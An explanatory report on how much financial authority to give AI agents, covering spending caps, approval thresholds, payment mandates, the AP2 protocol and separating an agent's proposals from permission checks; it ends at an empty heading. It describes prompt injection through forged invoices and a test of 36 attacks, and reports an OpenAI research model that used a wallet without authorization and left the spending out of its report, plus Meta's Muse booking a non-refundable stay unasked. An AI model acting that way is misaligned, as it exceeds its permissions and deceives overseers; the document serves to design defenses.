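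Han's table doesn't show which level the owner should assign to an action. It puts an autonomous trade of $40 in the same cell as one of $4 million.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*, a synthesis of published evidence, Sisodia (2026) chooses a level based on two properties of the decision.

| | Weak independent verification | Strong independent verification |
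|---|---|---|
| Higher consequence, harder to reverse | Human-owned: AI finds and reworks information, and a person decides | Co-decision: AI recommends or prepares, and a person signs off |
| Lower consequence, easier to reverse | Assist or experiment: a person checks the output before use | Bounded execution: selected actions run automatically, within limits |

The horizontal axis is the useful feature here. Better checks can move a small payment from "a person checks the output" to automatic execution, but a large, irreversible payment needs a signature however good the checks are. Sisodia cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA that is consistent with this. AI made some decisions automatically in 55 percent of the uses that financial firms reported, but the firms described only 2 percent of uses as fully autonomous.

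The vertical axis is less satisfactory because it combines size and reversibility, which don't always go together. Moving $20,000 between the bakery's own accounts is a large transaction but easy to reverse, while sending $5 in tokens to a wrong address is trivial but permanent. The matrix has no obvious cell for either. It also gives no figure at which a consequence becomes "higher", and Sisodia lists how to measure these properties consistently as an open research question.

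Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, supply figures, or at least places to put them. They call their scheme bounded action authority. For an agent s and a proposed action a, v(a) is the size of the action's consequence, usually in money, and κ(s) is the per-action ceiling. The agent may act alone if and only if

v(a) ≤ κ(s).

A larger action goes to a person for approval instead of being refused outright. A second limit, K(s), is the cumulative cap. It applies to everything the agent has done in a recent period of length Δ, such as the past 24 hours:

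Σ v(a) ≤ K(s), summed over all actions between t − Δ and t.

If the total exceeds the cap, the agent cannot act alone again until someone has reviewed what happened. For actions with no price, such as suspending a customer's account, the firm assigns a severity score and applies the same ceilings. Aldridge and Krawciw also want the people who set the ceilings to be independent of the team that built the agent. This gives a small business reason to be wary of a vendor's default limits.

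The scheme is meant for agents that serve a firm's customers, for example by granting refunds or raising credit limits, but the arithmetic works equally well for an agent that spends its owner's money. The evidence for the scheme is thin. The simulations concern other controls, and one of the case studies is a tribunal ruling that held Air Canada liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. A ceiling on payments would not necessarily have stopped the chatbot, because it made a statement rather than a payment. The case better supports asking whether an action binds anyone.

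The schemes treat some payments differently. Suppose the bakery sets κ at $400 and its agent proposes to pay $350 to a supplier it has never used. Under the ceiling alone, the agent can make the payment. Under Sisodia's matrix, the payment goes to a person because there is no order history to check it against. A $12,000 payment to the regular flour mill with a matching order goes to a person under both schemes. Han's table doesn't cover either decision, but it lists the records the owner should keep once the agent has the authority. Aldridge and Krawciw allow κ to vary with context, so the owner can also send payments to new payees to a person by setting κ to zero for those payments.

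### Why the ceiling ignores the agent's confidence

Neither inequality includes the agent's confidence. Aldridge and Krawciw leave it out because an agent can be highly confident and still wrong, as in their example of an agent that reads an ambiguous request as permission for something the customer never intended. A confidence test would pass that action because the agent is sure of it, but a ceiling limits the cost of the mistake however sure the agent is. Tomašev and colleagues note that current models tend to be overconfident even when they have their facts wrong.

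An attacker can also manipulate the agent's confidence. A forged invoice that includes the line "the owner has already approved this payment" may make the agent more certain than an honest invoice would.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) does not let the ceiling rise automatically, even when the agent has a good track record. Only a new grant from the user can raise it, whatever happens while the agent is running. The concern is that an agent may be able to manufacture evidence of its competence. An accurate record can also mislead, because two hundred flawless payments of $20 are weak evidence that the agent will handle a $20,000 payment correctly.

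Other designs do use confidence. Under the rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent asks a person if its chance of success falls below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds its spending limit. Even a highly confident agent must therefore ask before making a payment over the limit. Aldridge and Krawciw themselves keep a separate control that halts an agent when a measure of confidence inside the model drops. The two positions are compatible if confidence is used only to add requests for approval, never to waive them.

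### A formula for the approval threshold

None of this determines whether the ceiling should be $40 or $4,000, but a simple model gives a starting point. Suppose the agent proposes a payment of amount A that has probability p of being wrong. If it is wrong, the bakery recovers a share r and loses the rest. Without any review, the expected loss is p × (1 − r) × A.

A review costs c, which is mostly the owner's time, and the reviewer catches a share d of the wrong payments. On average the review then saves p × d × (1 − r) × A. Approval pays when this saving is greater than c, which means when

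A > c / (p × d × (1 − r)).

The following values are illustrative, not measured. Suppose c is $0.50 (about one minute at $30 an hour), one payment in a hundred is wrong, and the owner catches 60 percent of the wrong ones. If the bakery can recover 80 percent of a wrong payment, review saves an average of 0.12 cents per dollar reviewed, and the threshold is about $417. If it can recover nothing, the threshold falls to about $83.

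| Probability that a payment is wrong | Threshold if 80% is recoverable | Threshold if nothing is recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $4,167 | $833 |
| 1% | $417 | $83 |
| 5% | $83 | $17 |

Lonkar derives an equivalent rule for deciding when a person should check a figure that software has read from a document. The person should check it when q < 1 − r_H − c/L, where q is the probability that the figure is correct, L is the loss from an error and r_H is the probability that an error remains after review. Setting q = 1 − p, r_H = p × (1 − d) and L = (1 − r) × A gives the formula above. Lonkar concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every kind of figure, because the losses and review costs differ. They also differ between kinds of payment, so the bakery should expect to use several thresholds. His paper is theoretical and doesn't test the rule on real reviewers.

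### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that each payment is independent of the others, but an agent's mistakes tend to repeat. If it misreads one supplier's invoice layout and takes the order number for the amount, it will probably do so every week. Lonkar similarly warns that invoices from one supplier's template are not independent trials.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) builds this into a cost model in which each unreviewed action does more harm as the share of unreviewed actions grows, because later actions build on earlier mistakes. Without that effect, the cheapest policy is to review every action if the expected harm per action exceeds the review cost, and otherwise to review none. With it, reviewing some actions can be worthwhile even when the expected harm per action is below the review cost. In the book's example, the expected harm is a third of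 the review cost, yet the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions. These numbers depend on adjustable assumptions, but they are a reason for the bakery to make a quick check of a few random payments below the ceiling.

An attacker chooses the amount, so someone who learns that the bakery reviews payments above $417 will ask for $400. A thief also doesn't intend to return the money, so r is zero, and any payment a thief requests is wrong, so p is 100 percent. With those values, the threshold would be 83 cents. The owner can't know in advance which payments a thief has requested, and the amount doesn't help identify them, so the owner has to rely on the question about new recipients.

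The owner also rarely knows p. If an agent has made n independent payments without an error, the owner can be 95 percent confident only that its error rate is below roughly 3/n, the "rule of three" that Lonkar cites. After 300 clean payments, which take the bakery fifteen weeks, the true rate could still be 1 percent. Showing that it is below 0.1 percent would take about 2,995 clean payments, or nearly three years. Lonkar would require fresh testing after every change of model, and no small business will keep one model that long. The owner should therefore pick a cautious p and accept that the threshold is partly a guess.

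Finally, the formula counts only average losses, so it doesn't account for a single loss large enough to close the business. If the chance of a wrong payment were only 1 in 100,000 and nothing were recoverable, the threshold would be about $83,000. By the formula, a $30,000 payment would not be worth a 50-cent check, even though it would empty the bakery's account. The owner therefore needs a fixed upper limit on unchecked payments, based on how much the business could lose and stay open, regardless of the formula's result.

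A lesser weakness of the model is d, because reviewers catch fewer errors when requests pile up. A low threshold that produces forty requests a day may protect less than a higher one that produces four.

### Ten payments of $400

Suppose the owner rounds $417 down and sets the ceiling at $400. The bank's confirmation page then fails to load, and the agent treats the payment as failed and ends up paying the flour mill $400 ten times. Each payment is within the ceiling, so none requires approval, and $4,000 leaves the account. If the mill returns 80 percent, the bakery loses $800 and has less cash for wages until the refund arrives. If the recipient is a thief, the bakery loses all $4,000, more than an eighth of its bank balance.

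A cumulative cap of $1,000 limits the total the agent can pay without review. The first two payments go through, but the third would bring the total to $1,200, so it waits for the owner's approval. The owner can then see the first two in the list and phone the mill that day.

The period matters as well as the amount. If the cap resets at midnight, an agent can send $1,000 at 11:50 p.m. and another $1,000 at 12:10 a.m. The window in Aldridge and Krawciw's formula avoids this because it always covers the most recent stretch of time. A daily cap also misses slow losses. One extra payment of $400 a day stays under $1,000 but adds up to $12,000 in thirty days. The bakery's small payments normally total about $5,200 over thirty days, so a second cap of $7,500 for that period would stop the sixth extra payment.

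Caps can also limit things other than money. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a budget with six ceilings, including separate ones for the total damage an agent could do and for irreversible effects. An owner might allow no more than one irreversible action a week, of any size. In the same design, an agent that hands work to helper agents can only pass on what remains of its budget, so it can't gain a larger allowance by dividing the task. Aldridge and Krawciw add that firms should track the total across agents that share an underlying model, since one update from the vendor could make them all fail together. If the bakery runs three such agents, each with its own $1,000 cap, its combined exposure is $3,000.

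A cap will sometimes block legitimate purchases. In the week before a holiday, the bakery may well order $1,500 of butter and flour in small lots, and the owner will have to approve some of them by hand. This is a minor inconvenience, and the owner can raise the cap for the week.

### One bakery's decision rights

Per-action approval, unlike preparation, requires the agent to hold a working payment or signing tool all year. This is worth having for new suppliers, who turn up every few weeks, but not for something the bakery might do once. In the table below, rare actions are therefore limited to preparation or an earlier level.

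The other choice is what to show the owner. At the tier where Hsu and colleagues require a person to approve every material action, that person must also see the specific resource the action will affect. For a payment to a new supplier, this would mean the account name and number as well as the amount.

The amounts are examples, and they protect the bakery only if software outside the model enforces them.

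| Action | Level of authority | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Paying a known supplier | Execution under a mandate, up to $400 a payment, $1,000 in 24 hours and $7,500 in 30 days. Per-action approval above any of these | The agent can match the invoice to an order, and a supplier who wants more business will probably return an overpayment |
| Paying a new supplier | Per-action approval, at any amount | There is no history to check against, and a thief would look like any other new supplier |
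| Changing a supplier's bank details | Recommending. The agent reports the request, and the owner phones the supplier on a number already on file and makes the change | It moves no money itself, but it redirects every later payment to that supplier |
| Moving cash between own accounts | Execution under a mandate, between two named accounts, always leaving $8,000 for wages and bills | The money stays with the bakery, and the owner can move it back. A mistake costs a fee or delays a bill |
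| Buying a token | Preparing | Usually nobody can reverse the transfer, the price may fall, and a rare purchase saves too little time to justify standing power to make it |
| Renewing a subscription | Execution under a mandate if it is monthly, the terms are unchanged and the price has risen by no more than 5 percent. Per-action approval otherwise | The agent can compare it with last month's. A yearly term at $40 a month commits $480, which is over the ceiling |
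| Signing a lease | Recommending | Five years at $2,500 a month commits $150,000, five times the bakery's bank balance, and only the owner can judge whether the premises are right |

The rows depend on one another. The agent's permission to pay a known supplier without asking relies on the account number on file being genuine, so anyone who can change that number can use the agent's full payment mandate. After any change of bank details, the owner should treat the supplier as new and approve the next payment by hand.

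## Writing a payment mandate and checking it outside the model

To enforce the bakery's $400 ceiling, someone has to write it in a form that software can compare with a proposed payment, and the agent must have no way to bypass that software. Writing the limit is harder than it looks because everyday instructions leave most details unspecified.

### From one sentence to a mandate

The person with $10,000 in checking might tell an agent, "Keep my bills paid and my spare cash earning interest." A relative who knew the household could probably follow that instruction, but software can't check a payment against it because it gives no recipient, amount or date.

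Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a guide by a US law firm, recommends that providers of payment agents record the type of transaction, the amounts, the permitted merchants or categories, and the timing. It also recommends that they state how much discretion the agent has over anything the user didn't specify, require approval for riskier payments, and let users withdraw authority easily. The table below shows the sentence rewritten as a mandate that follows these recommendations. The amounts are examples, and the person could set them in the same way as the bakery's owner.

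| Field | What the mandate records | What the sentence left undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Pay four household bills in full and on time, then move the surplus to savings | Whether bills or interest come first, and whether "paid" means the card's full balance or only the minimum |
| Permitted actions | Pay a listed bill. On the last day of the month, move whatever exceeds $4,000 from checking to savings. Nothing else | How much cash is "spare", and whether the agent may open accounts, lock money into a fixed deposit or use an overdraft |
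| Recipients | The landlord, the electricity company, the phone company and the card issuer, at account numbers the person has confirmed, and the person's own savings account | Which payments count as bills. A parking fine might, and a debt to a friend might not |
| Per-action ceiling | Rent $1,800, electricity $200, phone $70, card $3,000, transfer to savings $3,000 | Every amount |
| Cumulative cap | One payment to each outside recipient and $5,100 to all of them together per calendar month | Whether there is any limit on the total |
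| Expiry | Six months after signing | Whether "keep" means this winter or for good |
| Conditions that require approval | A changed account number, a bill 25 percent above its recent average, or a payment that would leave less than $1,000 in checking | When the person wants to hear from the agent |
| Revocation | The person can stop the agent, or remove one recipient, in the banking app. The bank applies the change before the next payment | How to stop, and what happens to payments already scheduled |

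The word "spare" causes the most trouble. Suppose the $3,000 card bill is due on Friday and the rent a few days later. An agent working from the sentence alone might move $6,000 to savings today, leaving $4,000. After the card bill, the remaining $1,000 wouldn't cover the rent. If the agent instead pays the card first and then moves $3,000, the remaining $4,000 covers the rent. The mandate's $3,000 transfer limit would block the $6,000 transfer. Keeping the other $3,000 in checking costs about $8 to $12 a month in lost interest.

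The cap runs by calendar month. The rolling 30-day window that suited the bakery would block this household's March rent, because 1 February and 1 March are only 28 days apart. The four bills at their ceilings total $5,070, so a $5,100 cap covers one of each. In a month when the bills are low, the cap would also allow a second rent payment, so the mandate separately limits each outside recipient to one payment.

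Software can test a payment against every row except the first, which states the purpose. People will need the purpose when the other rows don't settle a question.

### A flight that meets every condition

Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight. The ticket meets everything the user specified, but the passenger has one hour between flights to clear customs and check the bags in again. The user could dispute the payment as unauthorised, arguing that a ticket has to be usable even if nobody wrote that down. Goodwin concludes that no party can specify every contingency, so a user can always object to some aspect of a purchase that they never saw or approved.

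A minimum connection time of two hours would have prevented this booking, but not one that lands after the last train or goes through a country where the passenger needs a transit visa. Whether a ticket is usable depends on the airport, the passenger and the day, and whoever writes the list can't know all of that in advance.

The mandate therefore needs a rule for whatever it leaves out. The agent can ask the user, refuse to proceed, or apply a default that the user chose beforehand.

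Suppose the ticket costs $400 and is non-refundable. Using the bakery's figures of 50 cents for a minute of attention and a 60 percent chance of spotting a mistake, asking the user saves money on average if more than about 1 ticket in 480 is unusable. Even if the user needs five minutes to read the itinerary, the break-even rate is only about 1 in 100. However, an agent that decides for itself when to ask won't ask about a problem it hasn't considered, such as customs. It is safer to trigger the question on a condition that software can check, such as a non-refundable fare.

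Refusing anything the user didn't specify works well for bills, because the agent then pays only listed recipients. But an agent with that rule would never book a flight, since every ticket has some feature the user never mentioned.

A default can help even when nobody foresaw the problem. "If in doubt, buy only what I can cancel" covers the short connection, the visa and the last train. But if the refundable fare costs $60 more, the default saves money only if more than 15 percent of such tickets turn out unusable. The default makes more sense for hotels, where free cancellation often costs little or nothing. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests*, which relays a Reuters investigation, one Meta employee reported that the company's Muse agent had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without authorisation. A rule against non-refundable bookings, enforced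 by separate software, would have stopped it. Meta described the reported cases as isolated incidents.

Goodwin describes the same trade-off for providers. A provider could treat a purchase as authorised once it meets the most important conditions, or make the user review the merchant's terms every time. The second option reduces risk but makes the product less attractive. Goodwin suggests pausing purchases that involve an unusual merchant, an atypical amount or a new payment method, and using software to read the merchant's terms and warn the user about bad ones.

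The household can use all three remedies. The agent refuses to pay a new recipient, asks about an electricity bill that has jumped by 25 percent, and pays the rent first if money is short.

### Why a limit in the prompt is not a control

Pasting the whole mandate into the agent's instructions doesn't limit what the agent can do, but it is still worth doing. A good model would probably follow the mandate nearly every time, and fewer bad proposals would mean fewer interruptions.

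A language model chooses its next action based on the user's instructions and the emails, invoices and web pages it reads for the task, all of which it processes together as text. If the instructions set a limit of $1,800, the model may still approve a payment of $1,850, because it doesn't compare the two amounts as reliably as a few lines of ordinary code would. Prompt injection is possible because a sentence planted in an invoice can also influence what the model does, even when it conflicts with the user's instructions. The bank can't enforce the limit because it receives the recipient and the amount but not the prompt.

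*Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) traces the problem to how the system is built. If a model controls execution, it can bypass a policy even when it has been told to follow it. A better model violates the policy less often but can still bypass it.

The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes AP2, an open standard for purchases by agents. It assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible at present, so it requires everyone who implements the protocol to treat every language model and agent as a potential attacker.

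### Shared logins and scoped access

A check is useful only if the agent's requests have to pass through it, so the bank is the natural place for one. If the agent has scoped access, the bank can attach the mandate to the agent's own permission. This doesn't work with a shared login, because the bank can't tell which requests came from the agent.

| | Shared login | Scoped access |
|---|---|---|
| Who the bank sees | The customer | The customer's agent |
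| What the agent can do | Everything the customer can | Only the operations in the permission |
| What a tricked agent could send to a stranger | The full $10,000, subject to the bank's own transfer limits | Nothing, if the bank accepts only listed recipients |
| How the person withdraws it | By changing the password, which also disconnects anything else that uses it | By cancelling one permission |

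Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that an August blog post from the cybersecurity centre of NIST, the US standards agency, listed people giving their agents too many credentials as an emerging problem. NIST is considering two older ideas as remedies: least privilege, which gives software only the access its task requires, and just-in-time credentials, which exist only while the task is running. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, also warned of consent exhaustion, since a person who has to grant a dozen narrow permissions a day may stop reading them.

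Muse combines the two kinds of access. When it buys something, Stripe's Link service creates a single-use card number, and The Paypers' *Meta launches Muse AI agent with Stripe link checkout* adds that Muse has no direct access to the user's passwords or payment details. A separate process called Sentinel must approve any action before it reaches the internet. This is well-designed scoped access to a card. But Search Engine Journal's *Meta Published 2 Documents About Muse And Only One Mentions Attacks* reports that Muse's activity appears to be the user's own to every website it visits, so a shop may receive a limited card without knowing that an agent is using it.

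A broad permission on the phone can undo a narrow one at the bank. In November 2026, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* described a Meta employee whose Muse agent reminded her to answer a message in Signal, an encrypted messaging app she had never knowingly connected to it. A colleague had found that Muse could read notifications on Android phones by default. Meta replied that Muse reaches other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. Both accounts may be true if people agree to "read notifications" without realising what notifications contain. Banks often text one-time passcodes to customers, so an agent with this permission may be able to read the codes meant to prove the customer is present. The person should therefore check what the agent can reach on the phone as well as at the bank.

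### AP2 with the user present

Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards. AP2 0.1 had an Intent Mandate, a Cart Mandate and a Payment Mandate, so a guide that mentions Cart Mandates is based on this older design. Its first release supported only purchases with the user present. Version 0.2, described in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a Checkout Mandate and a Payment Mandate and also covers purchases when the user is absent.

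Each mandate is a signed digital record. Anyone can verify the signature, and the check fails if someone has altered the record. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent is buying, and the agent gives it to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers the payee, the amount and the payment method. It goes to the credential provider (such as a digital wallet that holds the user's cards), the merchant's payment processor and sometimes the card network. According to the documentation of UCP, the Universal Commerce Protocol that works alongside AP2, the Checkout Mandate protects the business and the Payment Mandate protects the funds.

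Suppose the agent is buying a pair of shoes for $199 and the user is at hand.

1. The agent fills a cart. The merchant signs the checkout, which fixes the items and the price.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to a trusted surface, which is a screen run by ordinary software with no language model in it.
3. The trusted surface shows the purchase to the user, confirms who they are, for example by fingerprint, and signs both mandates. Each mandate contains a hash of the merchant's checkout, a short code calculated from its contents, so neither mandate fits a different cart.
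4. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment credential for this purchase.
5. The merchant compares the Checkout Mandate with the cart and starts the payment.
6. The payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this checkout. The merchant and the processor then return signed receipts.

Under this procedure, the user approves each action and leaves evidence of the approval. If a tricked agent swaps the $199 shoes for a $499 pair after the user has agreed, the hash no longer matches and the merchant must refuse. But only the user can catch the mistake if the agent puts the wrong shoes in the cart before the user agrees. When the user is present, AP2 often adds little, and according to its specification, an ordinary online checkout can often replace the whole procedure.

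### AP2 with the user absent

The protocol matters more when the user tells the agent to buy the shoes once the price drops below $100 and won't be there to approve the purchase. The agent first has to repeat back its interpretation of the request. The user confirms it, again by fingerprint or a similar method, and the trusted surface signs what AP2 calls open mandates. These contain conditions for a later purchase, such as which merchants and items are acceptable and how much the agent may spend. They also name the agent's public key, so that another program cannot use a stolen copy of the mandates. The specification recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish the task.

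At three in the morning the price falls to $95. The merchant signs a checkout. The agent drafts closed mandates for this exact purchase, signs them with its own key, and sends them with the open mandates from the evening before.

| Record | Who signs with the user present | Who signs with the user absent | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | Nobody, as there isn't one | The user, through the trusted surface | The merchant |
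| Open Payment Mandate | Nobody, as there isn't one | The user, through the trusted surface | The credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the network |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | The user, through the trusted surface | The agent | The merchant |
| Closed Payment Mandate | The user, through the trusted surface | The agent | The credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the network |

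The merchant and the credential provider each protect the user by comparing the finished purchase with the conditions the user signed, since the agent's signature proves little by itself. AP2 requires both to make this comparison in deterministic code, which always gives the same answer for the same input, even if they use AI for everything else.

If a merchant or credential provider cannot tell whether a purchase meets the conditions, AP2 lets it return an error called "unresolved_constraint", which brings the user back to approve the purchase directly. This still wouldn't catch Goodwin's flight, because a flight with a one-hour connection clearly meets every condition. Developers can add new types of condition to AP2, such as a minimum connection time, but someone has to anticipate the need for them.

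AP2's existing conditions cover most of the household's mandate. They include fields for allowed payees, a range of amounts, a total budget, execution dates, and recurring payments, such as monthly payments with a maximum of twelve. "Ask if the bill is 25 percent above average" would need a new type of condition. The sweep into savings doesn't fit because it involves no merchant or checkout. AP2 began with card payments, and bank transfers initiated by the payer are on its roadmap. For now, the bank would have to enforce the sweep rule itself.

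The user's signature may also be weaker evidence of consent than it appears. AP2 lets the company that provides the agent sign with its own key in place of the user's, if the other parties trust that company. It also lets one company fill several or all of the roles. Settling a dispute over whether the user agreed would then depend partly on the word of the company whose agent made the purchase.

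The budget is another weak point because it works only if somebody adds up what the agent has already spent. To prevent double spending, AP2's *Flow Examples* forbid the agent from creating overlapping mandates until it receives a receipt showing an error. But this rule depends on the agent obeying it, and the protocol otherwise treats the agent as a potential attacker, so a careful credential provider would keep its own count of the spending.

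### Card-network rules, Poppy and the Mills Review

Visa and Mastercard have issued their own rules or guidance for agent payments. According to Goodwin's summary of Visa's requirements, a company that lets users place orders through agents must register with the network, verify and authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that reflect the scope of what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. The third duty matters most here because it requires the company to apply the limits, not merely record them. A company that complies will probably avoid network fines, but its customers can still claim that the agent exceeded its authority, and who then bears the loss is a legal question.

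Mastercard's products show the difference between recording a limit and enforcing it. Its Verifiable Intent feature records what the consumer authorised, and an agent has used it to buy a cup of coffee in a live transaction. In June 2026, Mastercard introduced Agent Pay for Machines for businesses. According to The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments*, a business gives its agent separate credentials and defines permitted purchases and spending limits, which the system enforces at the point of payment. The bakery would want the second product because an enforced limit can prevent a $4,000 mistake, whereas a record helps the owner dispute it afterwards.

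Because companies use competing formats, merchants and banks may not be able to read a mandate from another company's system. In September 2026, Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International were working to make their protocols compatible, as McConvey (2026) reports in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*. EMVCo, the industry body behind the chip-card standard, is developing a framework that would show the parties to a card payment what the consumer authorised the agent to do. The parties don't routinely exchange this information today, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

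Meta and Sierra, a customer-service AI company, are working on an earlier step. Their planned Personal Agent Protocol, or "Poppy", would have an agent identify itself to a business as an agent. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra’s Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents* cites a finding that only 23 percent of merchants can clearly identify AI traffic. Under Poppy, an agent could begin as a guest, for instance to ask about a returns policy, and the customer could then give it read-only or write access to their account.

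This would be clearly better than a shared login, since the business would know it was dealing with an agent and could refuse or restrict it. But it falls well short of a mandate, because an agent with write access to a phone account might be able to sign up for a two-year plan as well as pay the $60 bill. When Meta and Sierra announced the protocol in October 2026, they had not yet published the first specification. Limits on specific actions and an extension for payments were only possible additions, according to The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol*.

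The Mills Review recommends that the FCA consider setting minimum conditions for agents that act for consumers, including "structured and verifiable mandates (scope, limits and revocation)." Such mandates would be closer to the household's table, but existing consent rules don't provide for them. Open banking, the UK system for sharing account data and starting payments through other firms, requires a person to click "approve", and Mills argues that this can't accommodate an agent that acts over days or weeks. A firm would need to check in real time whether each action falls within a "valid, live and properly scoped delegation of authority," without asking the customer to log in again.

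Each payment requires separate checks that the mandate is genuine, that the customer hasn't revoked it, and that it covers the payment in question. A mandate for the phone bill, for example, doesn't cover the rent. The UK has no standard way for a consumer to grant such authority across different financial products. Mills would prefer to develop one as part of Open Finance, the planned extension of open banking to savings, insurance and other products, but acknowledges that agents may spread before it is ready.

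### Separating the proposal from the permission

The household's sweep still needs a check that doesn't depend on a merchant. Gong and colleagues describe a general design for this, which they call authority–inference separation. The agent can propose a payment but cannot make one. Separate software decides whether to approve that exact payment, and each approval works only once.

The proposal has to be typed, meaning that every part of it goes in a fixed field. For the rent, the agent might propose paying $1,800 from a specified checking account to the landlord's account by bank transfer, under version 3 of the mandate. The agent can attach its reasons, but they don't count towards the decision. The proposal has no field for an emailed claim that "the owner has already approved this", and the software looks for an approval in its own records instead.

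The independent check compares the proposal with the mandate, the current policy, the state of the account and any approval the payment needs. It returns a permission or a refusal, with a code for the reason, such as "amount over ceiling". Gong and colleagues treat only this code as the official explanation. The model's description of its own reasoning may help diagnose a fault, but it could change if the model is asked again, while the check always gives the same answer for the same inputs.

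The permission goes to the payment software, which makes its own checks before any money moves. If I is the proposed action, h(I) a hash of it, and τ the permission, then

Execute(I, t) = 1 if and only if Verify(τ) = 1, Bind(τ, h(I)) = 1, t < t_exp and Unused(n) = 1.

The payment happens only if the permission is genuine, applies to this exact proposal, hasn't expired at time t, and carries a serial number n that nobody has used. In a single step, the payment software accepts the payment and marks the number as used. A smart contract can apply the same test on a blockchain.

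In the case of the bakery's ten $400 payments, the payment software would have refused the used permission when the agent tried again after the confirmation page failed to load. The agent could have submitted a new proposal, but if the mandate allowed only one payment per invoice, the check could have rejected it because the bakery had already paid that invoice.

If the check cannot read the mandate or the account balance, it blocks the payment. The household therefore needs a way to pay the rent by hand when the software is down. Gong and colleagues want firms to define such a procedure in advance, including who may use it and what records they must keep, because a procedure that people improvise during an outage can become a permanent way around the check.

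### The test with 36 attacks

Gong and colleagues built a prototype and compared it with two weaker designs. They wrote twelve scenarios for each of four areas: company treasury, trade finance, lending and investment. Of the 48 scenarios, 36 were attempts at an unauthorised action, 8 were legitimate payments or similar actions, and 4 were transactions in which the payment was made but the service was never delivered. The attacks included amounts over the limit, expired mandates, missing approvals, planted instructions, a recipient changed after the check, and reuse of an old permission.

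| Design | Attacks that got through | Legitimate cases accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Direct agent, with no separate check | 36 of 36 | 8 of 8 |
| Prompt-level policy, with checks in the software that runs the agent | 20 of 36 | 8 of 8 |
| Separated design | 0 of 36 | 8 of 8 |

The middle design let through 20 of the 36 attacks because it had no mechanism against five of the nine kinds tested. Each kind was tried in four areas, and the design let those five through in every area and stopped the other four in every area. The result should therefore not be read as a 56 percent chance of failure. Gong and colleagues say that other prompt-based controls need not fail at this rate.

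The label "prompt-level policy" can also mislead, because the test used no live model. The middle design was a fixed program that made some sensible checks before the final step, so the result does not show how often a real model ignores a limit in its prompt. It does show that an early check can be correct and still useless. If software approves a payment to the landlord and something then replaces the landlord's account number, the approval does not cover the changed payment.

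The figure of zero shows that the mechanism works as built against the attacks its builders wrote, but it is not a failure rate for real use. The test included no stolen keys, simultaneous requests or compromised checking software. Eight legitimate cases are also far too few to estimate how often a real check would wrongly delay a household's rent payment.

The two weaker designs marked the four transactions with undelivered services as complete once the payment had gone out. The separated design kept them open for somebody to resolve. For the bakery, the weaker designs would mark a flour order as complete once it was paid for, even if the flour never arrived.

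### What the check cannot do

The check relies entirely on information people supply. It can verify that the landlord's building manager signed a statement that the boiler works, but not that the boiler works. It can require the person's approval but can't verify that they read what they were approving.

Checking the mandate outside the model also gives power to whoever controls the check. Someone who can edit the mandate, or who holds the keys that sign permissions, can do more damage than the agent could. The agent must therefore have no way to change its own mandate, and raising a limit should need at least as much approval as a large payment. If the person revokes the agent's authority after a permission is issued but before the bank uses it, the payment may still go out unless revocation also cancels outstanding permissions.

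Most importantly, the check enforces the mandate even when the mandate is wrong. If the person types $18,000 instead of $1,800 as the ceiling for rent, a $5,000 payment at the start of the month is within both the ceiling and the monthly cap, and only the rule about unusually high bills would stop it. If the person confirmed a thief's account number as the landlord's, the check will approve the payment to the thief every month until the mandate expires. If the mandate had allowed transfers of up to $6,000 to savings on any day, the check would have approved the transfer that left the rent unpaid, with a reason code showing no problem.

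## Giving an agent limited control of a crypto wallet

The household's bank can enforce a mandate because every payment passes through it. A crypto user often has no such institution, so the limits have to be built into the wallet. They work only if the agent has no key that bypasses them.

### What a private key permits

A crypto wallet holds private keys, which are long secret numbers used to sign instructions to move tokens. The tokens themselves are recorded on a blockchain. The network checks that the signature matches the account and that the account holds enough tokens, but it does not check who produced the signature or whether the owner agreed.

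CoW DAO's *About EIP-7702* explains that Ethereum, a blockchain that can also run programs, has two kinds of account. Whoever holds the private key to an ordinary account controls it completely. Code governs the other kind, usually called a smart account, and can impose conditions such as a spending limit. An agent with the key to an ordinary account can move everything in it, whatever its instructions say, because the network, like a bank, never receives those instructions. Keeping a copy of the key doesn't help the user much, because the agent's copy still works. The key can't be changed like a password, so the user would have to move the tokens to a new account.

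In June 2026, an OpenAI research model showed how little instructions matter once software has a working key. According to Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, the model's task was to get a trading app running on a test version of Ethereum. Nobody had given it a funded wallet or permission to spend tokens, but it gained access to a wallet without authorization and paid the fees with tokens that had little real value. Internal logs show that the model considered whether it had permission and decided the spending was acceptable, partly because the tokens had no cash value. It left the spending out of its final report, and OpenAI found out 91 days later, during an audit.

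It is also easiest for agents to get this kind of power on public blockchains. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, points out that software can't become a customer in ordinary finance on its own, because somebody has to open an account and pass identity checks. On a public ledger, an address controlled by software can start trading without either step, though Gong adds that this doesn't make it safer.

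### Three losses and the missing limits

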